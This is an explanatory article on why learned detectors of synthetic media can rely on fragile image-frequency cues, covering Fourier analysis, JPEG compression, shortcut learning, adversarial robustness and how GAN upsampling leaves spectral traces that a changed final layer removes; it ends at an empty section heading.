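# Spectral shortcuts in learned safety detectors

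## What are image frequencies, and when is relying on them a shortcut?

A safety detector is a trained classifier that scores an input (a photograph, a video clip, a voice recording, a message) for being synthetic or harmful, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. News desks and online platforms use detectors to pick out AI-generated media, and AI companies use them to screen what people send to a model. A detector learns its rule from labelled examples, and that rule may rest on patterns that people cannot see or hear. In images, many of these patterns are fine, regular variations in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which engineers describe by their frequency. If a detector relies on such a pattern, resaving or shrinking an image may change the result even though the picture looks the same. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when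 conditions change, and a spectral shortcut is one that consists of the strength or pattern of certain frequencies.

### An image as a sum of waves

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The same image can also be described as a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. The Fourier transform converts the first description into the second. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) explains that the transform specifies how much of a wave at each frequency the signal contains. Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across the image. The shading on a cheek is mostly low frequency, while hair, film grain and crisp edges need high frequencies.

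For an image f with M columns and N rows, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform, in the scaling of MIT's *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025), a set of lecture slides, is

F(u, v) = (1/MN) · Σ f(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/M + vy/N)),

where the sum runs over every pixel (x, y). The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine and a sine together. In effect the formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by stripes with u cycles across and v cycles down, and averages the products. If the image contains no such stripes, the products cancel. The size of F(u, v) is the strength of that wave, and its angle records where the stripes sit. The collection of strengths is the spectrum. The inverse formula adds all the waves back together and returns every pixel exactly, so the transform itself loses nothing.

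For example, a row of four pixels might have the values 10, 12, 10, 12. The zero-frequency term is the average, (10 + 12 + 10 + 12)/4 = 11. The term for two cycles is (10 − 12 + 10 − 12)/4 = −1, and the remaining terms are zero. So the row is a constant 11 plus a pattern that alternates between −1 and +1.

That alternation is also the highest-frequency wave a row of pixels can represent. A full cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the peak and one for the trough, so a row of N pixels can represent frequencies only up to N/2 cycles, called the Nyquist limit. A wave of three cycles over four pixels would exceed this limit, but its values at those pixels are the same as those of a wave of one cycle running the other way.

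Researchers who want to know which frequencies matter usually split the spectrum in two. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) place zero frequency at the centre of the spectrum and draw a circle of radius r around it. Transforming only the terms inside the circle back gives the low-frequency image, and transforming only those outside gives the high-frequency image. The two add up to the original. The radius is a free choice, so the meaning of "high frequency" depends on where the circle is drawn. In one demonstration, Wang and colleagues set r = 12 for images 32 pixels wide, three quarters of the way to the Nyquist limit of 16, but another paper may use the same term with a much smaller radius.

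A single curve makes it easier to compare whole collections of images. *Frequency Bias Matters* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of image detectors, combines the strengths around each ring of equal radius to produce a radial profile, which has one number per frequency. The profile discards direction, so vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width appear at the same point on the curve. An isolated spike, which can be the most informative feature of a spectrum, may also be hard to see once it is combined with the rest of its ring.

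### Why the fine detail is faint, and what JPEG does to it

Photographs of the world have a regular radial profile. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes the classic measurement, which Ruderman and Bialek made in the 1990s from pictures of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park. They found that power, the squared strength of a wave, followed S(k) = A/k^(2−η), where k is the spatial frequency, A reflects the overall contrast and η is a small correction. If we ignore η, each doubling of the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. In an image 256 pixels wide, the power at the Nyquist limit is then about 1/16,000 of the power at one cycle per image width.

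The usual explanation is that the world consists of objects of all sizes, and that brightness changes slowly within an object and jumps at its edge. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) says researchers have known about the pattern since 1987 and calls it a remarkably robust property of natural images.

The power law is less robust at the highest frequencies. In *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023), fifteen patches of one photograph all followed a power law with an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies, but at high frequencies camera calibration, optical blur and post-processing shaped the curve, whatever the patch showed. The same paper warns that changing a picture's tones can greatly alter its power spectrum even if the picture looks the same. Both points matter for detectors. A generator (a model that produces synthetic images, video or sound) might leave a faint trace in the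 same band where lenses and editing software leave theirs.

JPEG compression stores this band least precisely. An encoder cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 wave strengths, using a cosine-based relative of the Fourier transform. It then divides each strength by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. Any strength smaller than half its step becomes zero, and a decoder can't recover it. The standard, ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), lets the encoder's developer choose the step sizes. In its example table for brightness, the step is 16 for the block's average, drops to as little as 10 at slightly higher frequencies, and rises to around 100 for the finest detail. For colour, the steps reach 99 well before the highest frequencies.

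Suppose every row of a block alternates 10, 12, 10, 12. The largest wave strength this alternation produces is about 7, at the highest horizontal frequency. The example step there is 61, so the strength rounds to zero. The smaller strengths it produces at other frequencies also round to zero, and the block comes out flat.

People hardly notice such losses, partly because the fine detail had so little power to begin with, and partly because the committee derived its example steps from tests of what viewers can see. ITU notes that with steps half as large, the result is "usually nearly indistinguishable" from the source. *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* describes a more refined approach, which sets each step so that its error stays near the threshold of visibility. People can still see high frequencies when they are strong enough. JPEG keeps a strong wave at any frequency,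 and a viewer would notice if a letter lost its crisp edge. Wang and colleagues state as an assumption that a person perceives only the low-frequency image, and they show that this holds in some cases.

### Scores, thresholds and a detector that fails

A detector makes a false positive when it flags a real photograph or a harmless message, and a false negative when it misses a synthetic or harmful item. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more fakes through. Because real items usually far outnumber fakes, even a low false-positive rate can produce many errors. At a rate of 1 per cent, a detector that checks a million real photographs will wrongly flag ten thousand of them.

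To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores above a randomly chosen real item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three fakes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real images score 0.5 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If compression then halves every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.6 goes from catching two of the three fakes to catching none. A high AUC on compressed images therefore doesn't guarantee that a deployed detector, whose threshold is already fixed, still works.

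The four-pixel row gives the simplest case of a spectral shortcut. Suppose every row from a generator carries the alternation, while real rows in the training data are smooth. A detector that measures the strength at the Nyquist limit and flags anything above 0.5 makes no errors, and its AUC is 1. A mild blur that averages each pixel with its neighbour then turns every 10 and every 12 into 11. This removes the cue, though no pixel changes by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector now misses every fake, and its AUC falls to 0.5. Changing the threshold cannot help, because real and synthetic rows get the same score.

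Averaging neighbouring pixels weakens high frequencies more than low ones. It multiplies a wave of k cycles over N pixels by cos(πk/N), which is 0 at the Nyquist limit but 0.98 for a wave 16 pixels long. Operations that keep low frequencies and remove high ones are called low-pass filters, and shrinking an image usually involves one.

### What the word "shortcut" runs together

The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* sorts the rules a network might learn by where they fail. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut works on those new examples too, and fails only when the data differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works in all these cases. One of the paper's examples is a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from a number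 of hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A test set from the same hospitals could not have exposed this, and collecting more scans from them would not have helped.

People have a fair idea of what rule a classifier should use to recognize cows or pneumonia, but not of what rule it should use to detect synthetic media. Whether a camera or a generator made a picture is a fact about its history, and the evidence may well be invisible. So using cues that no person can see does not by itself mean a detector is relying on a shortcut, and the word "shortcut" covers situations that call for different responses.

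A detector may rely on a real but fragile pattern that the generator leaves in its images, perhaps from the way it enlarges them. The detector will do well on new, unaltered images from the same generator but badly once someone compresses the files. The remedy is to train it on processed images or find a cue that survives processing.

A shortcut is worse when it comes from how the data were collected. If the real images in a training set are all JPEG files and the synthetic ones are not, a detector can score perfectly by recognising JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators. It then fails on fakes saved as JPEGs. The data need to be fixed, because a more sophisticated detector trained on the same files would probably learn the same shortcut.

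A predictive cue that keeps working across the cameras, file formats and edits the detector will be used on is not a shortcut, even if it consists only of frequencies. But a cue is only stable relative to particular changes, so one that still works after compression may fail on images from the next generator.

Band removal, a common experiment that deletes one range of frequencies from the input to see whether the decision changes, cannot tell these situations apart. If a detector fails without high frequencies, it was using them, but the result would look the same whether it relied on a fragile trace or an accident of file format. Spectral shortcuts can also involve low frequencies. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023), networks relied on whichever frequencies separated the classes most easily, low or high, and the resulting shortcuts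 could consist of shapes as well as textures.

### Ordinary processing and a deliberate opponent

An adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to make a classifier err, is a harder test than the blur in the example, which was not chosen to cause errors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions that show how much harder. Let y be +1 for synthetic and −1 for real, and let f(x) be the value of a feature, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst allowed change to each input.

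The detector's score f(x) is +1 when the alternation is present and −1 when it is absent, and the label y is +1 for synthetic rows and −1 for real ones. With equal numbers of each, the average of y·f(x) on untouched rows is 1. The blur removes the alternation, and with it the information the detector uses, so every row scores −1. That is right for the real rows and wrong for the synthetic ones, so the average falls to 0. An opponent who can shift any pixel value by 1, in real and synthetic rows alike, can remove the alternation from the synthetic rows and add it to the real ones. The alternation then marks real rows instead of synthetic ones, so the detector is wrong every time and the average falls to −1.

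Removing fragile cues may not remove all of an opponent's opportunities, because adversarial weakness may have other sources, as Ilyas and colleagues themselves note. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate two sources by experiment. They attacked a network trained to recognise everyday objects and checked whether the attacks also fooled sibling networks, trained identically from different random starts. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label about 95 per cent of the time after random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, as one would expect if they exploited patterns in the data that any such network learns. Under the same changes, about 86 per cent of images made so as not to fool the siblings went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs, weaknesses specific to one set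 of trained weights. The proportions might be different for a safety detector, but a detector with no fragile cues left could still have such bugs.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Adversarial tests commonly limit the change to each pixel to a few brightness levels, but everyday processing has no such limit. For example, averaging two neighbouring pixels across a sharp edge, one at 20 and the other at 220, changes each by 100 levels.

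## Do ordinary image classifiers use frequencies people cannot see?

Much of the evidence on spectral shortcuts comes from ordinary image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph. People know how a cat differs from a truck, so they can more easily notice when a network uses something else to tell them apart. Most of the experiments use one of two public datasets. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, usually resized to 224 × 224 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes.

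### Faint detail is enough to name many objects

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. When only the highest frequencies were kept, the pictures were so faint that the researchers had to amplify them before a reader could see anything, yet a network trained on them classified more than 50 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. When only the lowest frequencies were kept, leaving simple blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30 per cent.

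These results prove that the information is in the images, but not that a network trained on normal photographs uses it. Haohan Wang and colleagues came closer to showing that it does. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images, then gave it the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of test images separately. For some images, the network correctly classified the high-frequency part, which looks almost black to a person, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original.

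In a blog post about the work, Haohan Wang put the number of such images at about 600, and CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000, so the effect is real but far from universal. Wang also denies that networks inherently tend towards high frequencies. Training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) had 14 people and 76 networks sort greyscale photographs into 16 categories while noise covered one band of frequencies. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer depends on that band. People depended on a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), at about 28 to 56 cycles per image. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide and extended beyond the human band in both directions, so some noise that doesn't change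 a person's answers will mislead a network.

This experiment measures which frequencies people use, a narrower set than the frequencies they can see. Someone may well notice fine stripes across a picture of a bear and ignore them.

### The Fourier heat map and the cost of robustness

Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies disturb a network most. Their tool, the Fourier heat map, tests one frequency at a time. For a chosen cell (i, j) of the spectrum, they build a striped pattern U that contains only that wave, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. They multiply it by a strength v and by r, a random choice of +1 or −1, and add it to the image X:

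X̃ = X + r·v·U.

They do this separately in each colour channel, for many test images, and record the share the network now gets wrong. That error rate sets the colour of cell (i, j). They repeat the procedure for other frequencies to fill in the map, which has the lowest frequencies at the centre.

The CIFAR-10 heat maps use waves with an L2 norm of v = 4, on pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this is a typical change of about 32 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a viewer would see the stripes. A heat map therefore measures how easily each wave disturbs a network, not whether the network relies on detail too faint to see.

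The map showed that an ordinarily trained network had high error rates at all but the very lowest frequencies. Training on images with added random pixel noise (noise augmentation) or adversarial perturbations (adversarial training) made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones.

The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies common kinds of damage to the test images at five levels of severity. The table shows the accuracies Yin and colleagues reported, in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

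| Training | Speckle noise | JPEG | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 80 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Noise augmentation | 92 | 91 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 82 | 85 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| AutoAugment | 81 | 81 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Fog and contrast changes mainly alter low frequencies, whereas random noise has a much larger share of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does. Training a network to ignore fine detail makes it rely more on broad shading, which fog disturbs. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ford and others in which adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent.

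AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training, had the best average score and avoided most of the trade-off, though it scored slightly below ordinary training on the pixelation corruption. The researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark tests for them.

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a network on fog-like noise would help it cope with fog. They added random noise to the training images, matching the noise's typical strength at each frequency to that of the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent, and it also did worse in light fog. The researchers tentatively suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies far more easily than low ones, because photographs hold most of their information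 at low frequencies. The result also shows that a disturbance's spectrum does not fully determine its effect, since two disturbances can match in strength at every frequency and still affect a network very differently.

### Removing fine detail does not cure the weakness

If invisible detail makes networks fragile, removing it might help. Haohan Wang and colleagues tried a mild version of this remedy by changing the network rather than the image. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. A kernel responds weakly to fine detail when its neighbouring weights are similar, and adversarially trained networks tend to have such smooth kernels. So the researchers smoothed the first-layer kernels of an ordinary network by mixing each weight with its neighbours.

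Smoothing the kernels raised accuracy from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent under a strong white-box attack limited to about 8 brightness levels per pixel, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. A network with adversarial training did better on both, with 40.3 per cent under attack and 70.7 per cent on clean images. Smoothing a network's kernels doesn't make it robust, even though robust networks tend to have smooth kernels.

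Filtering the images before they reach the network seemed to work much better and stopped most of the attacks the group tried, but Haohan Wang warns against treating this as a solution. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which measures how the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The filter hides the gradient, so those attacks fail, but the network's underlying weaknesses remain.

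The heat maps are a second reason for doubt, because they show that an ordinary network made errors at nearly every frequency. An attacker restricted to low frequencies should therefore still be able to find errors. Yin and colleagues conclude that JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence, should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) steered networks towards particular frequencies by replacing 30 or 50 per cent of the training images with versions that stayed intact only in a chosen frequency band. Networks steered towards low frequencies became modestly more robust to attack. Steering them towards the band that people use did not help and sometimes hurt. Greater reliance on that band had correlated almost perfectly with robustness in a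 set of networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, but it was apparently not the cause.

### What "low frequencies first" means

Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which researchers call spectral bias. This well-known principle seems to suggest that networks would use fine detail only as a last resort. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the bias by training a network to turn a number between 0 and 1 into the sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over that range and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest was ten times as strong as the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gives a theoretical estimate that, for simple networks, the time needed to learn a wave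 of frequency k grows as k², so a wave ten times as fast would take about a hundred times as long.

These are frequencies of the function the network computes, meaning how quickly its output changes as its input changes, rather than frequencies of an image. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) calls the first kind response frequency and the second input frequency, and the two can differ completely.

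In the earlier row of four pixels with values 10, 12, 10, 12, a detector can measure the alternation by adding the second and fourth pixels and subtracting the first and third. This pattern has the highest frequency the row can hold. But the detector's score rises or falls steadily as any one pixel changes, so the rule is about as simple a function as possible, and spectral bias gives no reason to expect a network to learn it late. A rule with high response frequency would instead flip its answer back and forth under small changes to the input, as a network might need to do to memorise random labels.

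Some evidence supports a version of the principle that does concern image frequencies. Haohan Wang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with its correct labels and another with the labels shuffled at random. After one pass through the data, the first network recognised about 40 per cent of the training images from their lowest frequencies alone. The second barely learned to use those frequencies. Because the two networks had the same design, the early preference for low frequencies must have come from the link between images and labels. The researchers suggest that the broad, visible content predicts the labels best because people organised and labelled the dataset by looking at it.

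They checked this by training networks on either the low or the high frequencies of images and testing them on complete images. With the dividing radius at 12, the low-frequency network scored 75 per cent and the high-frequency network scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing. The high-frequency networks of Yin and colleagues did far better, but their test images had gone through the same filter as their training images. A rule learned from fine detail alone can work well on filtered images and fail on complete ones.

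Shunxin Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the data determine the order. They divided the spectrum into four bands and generated four artificial datasets of 32 × 32 images, each built around one band. Each dataset had four classes. One class contained only frequencies from the chosen band. Two classes used the other three bands, one of them with an added pattern, and the last class used the whole spectrum.

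During the first 500 steps of training, ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in all four datasets, including the one where that class contained only the highest frequencies. This shows that a network will quickly learn to use fine detail when it is the easiest cue. The researchers designed the single-band class to be the simplest, so we cannot infer from this experiment how often fine detail is the easiest cue in real photographs.

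### Shortcuts made of a few frequencies

For real photographs, the same group developed what they call a dominant frequency map. They deleted one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much this raised the network's loss, a measure of its error. The map for that class consists of the 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered every test image, of every class, to keep only those frequencies.

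If the network still recognises most filtered images of the class, the few frequencies left in them are enough for recognition. If it also assigns many filtered images from other classes to this one, it is responding to the frequencies themselves, whatever object they came from. Wang and colleagues treat high rates of both as the sign of a shortcut. The table gives the two rates in per cent, correct recognitions first and false ones second, for three of the ten ImageNet classes they studied.

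| Network and training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| ResNet-18 with altered textures | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 16 / 5 | 70 / 23 | 42 / 4 |

AutoAugment weakened the shortcuts for zebras and ships. AugMix, another mixture of image transformations, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the ship one. Replacing the textures of objects, so that the network had to rely on shape, removed both shortcuts but created a strong new one for Siamese cats. The larger network mostly lost the zebra shortcut but acquired one for airliners. A transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, was also vulnerable. It recognised 92 per cent of container ships from frequencies the group had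 selected using a ResNet-18.

The zebra shortcut affected performance on new images. The group assembled drawings, toys and sculptures of related objects, with horses standing in for zebras. ResNet-18 labelled 3 per cent of the horses as zebras, against an average match rate of 37 per cent across all ten classes. The test is a little unfair, since a horse is not a zebra, but the network had evidently learned stripes and very little about the animal's shape. Fishing boats, which share textures with container ships, had an above-average match rate of 43 per cent. A new test set can therefore overstate how well a network generalises if it contains the same shortcut.

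Deleting frequencies one at a time may miss those that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search random groups of frequencies and narrow them down in stages. In tests on the same ten classes, ResNet-18 recognised 88 per cent of airliners using the frequencies found this way, compared with 8 per cent using those found by the older method, so the earlier results had probably missed some shortcuts. The new search can also cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes in about nine days on one processor, while the older method would have needed nearly a year.

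At that scale, strong shortcuts were uncommon. With about 5 per cent of the frequencies, ResNet-18 recognised more than half the images in 22 classes, ResNet-50 in 33, a standard vision transformer in 54, and a compact transformer called CCT in 142. Each network recognised more than 90 per cent of the images in only one to three classes. The search may overlook some strong shortcuts, so the true counts may be higher.

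Networks often recognised the classes with shortcuts better than other classes after noise, blur or weather effects were added, and under a simple adversarial attack. They did worse on these classes in cartoons and paintings, which lack the original textures. CCT had the most classes with shortcuts. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images but scored higher on corrupted ones, 57.7 per cent against 48.9. Geirhos and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a rule is a shortcut only if it fails when conditions change. A small set of frequencies that is enough to recognise a class is therefore not always a shortcut in their sense.

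### When the shortcut is at the low end

The strongest evidence that the data determine which frequency band a classifier uses comes from tasks in which fine texture should decide the answer. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, fabrics, ground surfaces and AI-generated images, among others. They removed more and more frequencies from the training and test images, starting with the lowest, and trained a new network at each step.

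Deleting low frequencies made the networks more accurate. Removing only the lowest component, the average level of each colour channel, raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ground surfaces from 69 to 76 per cent. Across the texture tasks, the gains reached 10 per cent on ordinary test images and 40 per cent in artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6 per cent. The researchers attribute the effect to shading, backgrounds and camera effects. These are few and easy to learn, so a network learns them early and makes too little use of finer detail that predicts the answer better.

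In one experiment, Şirin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 detector to recognise images from the generator Midjourney and tested it on images from another generator, Glide. Removing low frequencies improved the detector's accuracy by up to 25 per cent. It had relied too much on broad, visible variation and too little on fine detail, the reverse of the problem in the four-pixel example.

Even among photographs of objects, the most useful frequencies depend on the task. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) reports that distinguishing closely related categories depends on high frequencies far more than general classification does. On one such task, accuracy collapsed under heavy blurring, which removes high frequencies, but fell only gradually as low frequencies were removed.

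The network's design and training still have some influence on which frequencies it uses. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that self-attention, which transformers use to combine image patches, weakens high frequencies layer by layer. Şirin and colleagues found that removing low frequencies did not help transformers on fabrics, which they attribute partly to a stronger bias towards low frequencies. By contrast, Haohan Wang and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales signals inside a network, made ResNet-18 use more high-frequency detail, probably because it amplifies signals that would otherwise be too faint to matter.

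These influences change how readily a network learns to use a cue, but the cue has to be in the data first. Networks relied on texture to recognise zebras, shape for Siamese cats, and average colour for ground surfaces. The cues available to a detector depend on how the generator makes its images and how the real images were collected, so a test that deletes only high frequencies could miss the shortcut.

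## Why do AI-generated images have unusual frequencies?

Most image generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it into a full-size picture. Each enlargement, called upsampling, adds pixels, and the way it fills them in affects the image's spectrum. Researchers first studied this in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The generator typically doubles the width and height of its grid several times.

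### What doubling does to a row of pixels

Take a row of pixels x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on. Its spectrum is

X(ω) = Σ x[n] · e^(−iωn),

where ω is the frequency in radians per pixel. A constant row has ω = 0, and the Nyquist limit is ω = π. Because n is a whole number, adding 2π to ω changes nothing, so X repeats every 2π.

The simplest way to double the row is to insert a zero after every pixel. The new row has y[2n] = x[n], and its odd-numbered pixels are zero. Only the even-numbered pixels contribute to the sum, so

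Y(ω) = Σ x[n] · e^(−iω·2n) = X(2ω).

As ω rises from 0 to π, 2ω rises from 0 to 2π, so the lower half of the new spectrum holds the whole old spectrum, squeezed to half its width, and the upper half holds a mirror image of it. At the Nyquist limit, Y(π) = X(2π) = X(0), so the row's average brightness reappears as the fastest possible alternation. A flat row of 11, 11 becomes 11, 0, 11, 0, which is a constant 5.5 plus an alternation between +5.5 and −5.5. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the mirror image adds a lot of power at the highest frequencies, where photographs have the least.

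A later filter has to remove the copy. Many early GANs used transposed convolution, which inserts zeros and then applies a small filter with learned weights. The ideal filter would keep all frequencies below π/2 and remove all those above it. But a symmetric filter with three weights b, a, b multiplies a wave of frequency ω by a + 2b·cos ω, and this factor changes gradually over the whole frequency range. The filter can remove the alternation at π completely, but it cannot cut off sharply at π/2.

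Another option is to repeat each pixel, which engineers call nearest-neighbour scaling. Then

Y(ω) = X(2ω) · (1 + e^(−iω)),

and the size of the term in brackets is 2|cos(ω/2)|. This is zero at the Nyquist limit, so a flat row stays flat. Three quarters of the way to the limit, however, the factor is still 0.77, compared with 2 at zero frequency. Some of the copy survives, which is why a row of 10, 12 turns into the small staircase 10, 10, 12, 12. Bilinear scaling fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours. Its factor is 2cos²(ω/2), or 0.29 at the same point, so it removes more of the copy but also weakens more of the genuine detail below π/2.

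Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, saw both effects in a small network trained to restore images shrunk to half their size. Transposed convolution added a large amount of high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little fine detail. They then penalised the network for mismatches between the radial profiles of its output and of real images. Even a heavy penalty could not correct the spectrum when a single 3 × 3 filter followed the upsampling step, but three layers of 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced the error.

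### The first spectral detectors

Several groups soon built detectors on these differences. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) reduced each image to two numbers from the top quarter of its radial profile, the strength at the start of that band and how fast it fell. In real faces, the strength at first fell roughly as the fourth power of frequency, but in images from most of the generators it stayed almost flat. A simple classifier that compared each image with its five nearest neighbours was 99.2 per cent accurate across five generators.

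JPEG compression lowered the accuracy to 94.4 per cent at quality 95, a common default, and to 83.9 per cent at quality 85. The classifier still recognised compressed images from one generator, VQ-VAE2. Unlike the other generators' images, these had too little fine detail rather than too much, so compression had little to remove.

Durall and colleagues used the whole radial profile and needed only 16 labelled images to perfectly separate real high-resolution faces from generated ones. In that collection too, the fakes had less high-frequency power than the real photographs.

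Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, kept the full two-dimensional spectrum and found grid-like patterns in images from four kinds of GAN. On faces from StyleGAN, one of the four, a linear classifier scored 100 per cent using frequencies and 75.8 per cent using pixel values.

To test whether upsampling was responsible, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms with three upsampling methods. The linear classifier scored 98.2 per cent with nearest-neighbour upsampling, 86.0 with bilinear and 84.2 with a wider smoothing filter. A small neural network still separated all three sets from real photographs perfectly. The group expected this kind of detection to remain usable, because every GAN has to turn a small input into a large image.

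### Changing one layer

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) doubted that the excess was inherent to these generators. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, they reasoned from the Nyquist limit that a generator's inner layers, which work on smaller grids, cannot represent the highest frequencies of the finished image. An error at those frequencies therefore probably comes from the last step that doubles the grid size. They changed only that step of the generator and kept the training method the same.

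They trained three GANs with the same design but different training objectives (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) on 128-pixel-wide images of celebrity faces. Each GAN had a standard version with transposed convolution and 12 variants, which differed in their scaling method (zero insertion, nearest-neighbour or bilinear) and in the number and size of the filters that followed. Every generator that inserted zeros had the high-frequency discrepancy, whatever filters followed. Of the 24 variants with nearest-neighbour or bilinear scaling, 22 avoided it. Their images were similar in quality to those of the original GANs on a standard measure.

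Chandrasegaran and colleagues then rebuilt Dzanic and colleagues' detector, trained it on images from each standard GAN, and tested it on the variants. The table gives the percentage of fakes the detector caught when a single layer of 5 × 5 filters followed the last scaling step.

| Last scaling step | DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion | 84.8 | 88.2 | 99.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
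| Bilinear | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The detection rate stayed below 0.5 per cent for all 24 nearest-neighbour and bilinear variants. More training data did not help, and two stronger classifiers using the same features never caught more than 5 per cent of the fakes. A classifier that used the entire radial profile, as Durall and colleagues had done, caught 11 per cent of the fakes from one variant and about 1 per cent or less from each of the others.

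The change also worked on bedroom images, but only partly on StarGAN, which alters existing photographs. Bilinear scaling removed the discrepancy and the detector caught none of the images, but nearest-neighbour scaling left it and the detector caught 52 per cent. The researchers set out to find counterexamples to the claim that the excess is unavoidable, and a few are enough to refute it. They do not claim that their change always works.

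Chandrasegaran's tests also cast doubt on the penalty that Durall and colleagues had proposed as a fix. The published code for the penalty used nearest-neighbour scaling and three layers of 5 × 5 filters in the last step, and in most of the tests this combination matched real spectra without any penalty.

The modified generators may still have left a spectral trace that the experiment did not detect. The detectors had been trained only on images from the standard GANs, and the radial profile hides any pattern that depends on direction. Frank and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the full spectra of images from the same bilinear StyleGAN, and the classifiers could still tell fakes from photographs.

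Even so, the excess high-frequency power came from a design choice, and a developer can remove it without trying to evade detection. GAN designers had already started to replace transposed convolution with interpolation, because transposed convolution left visible checkerboard patterns. A detector that relies on the excess power uses a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it fails once someone changes the generator's last layer.

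### What the decoder adds and removes

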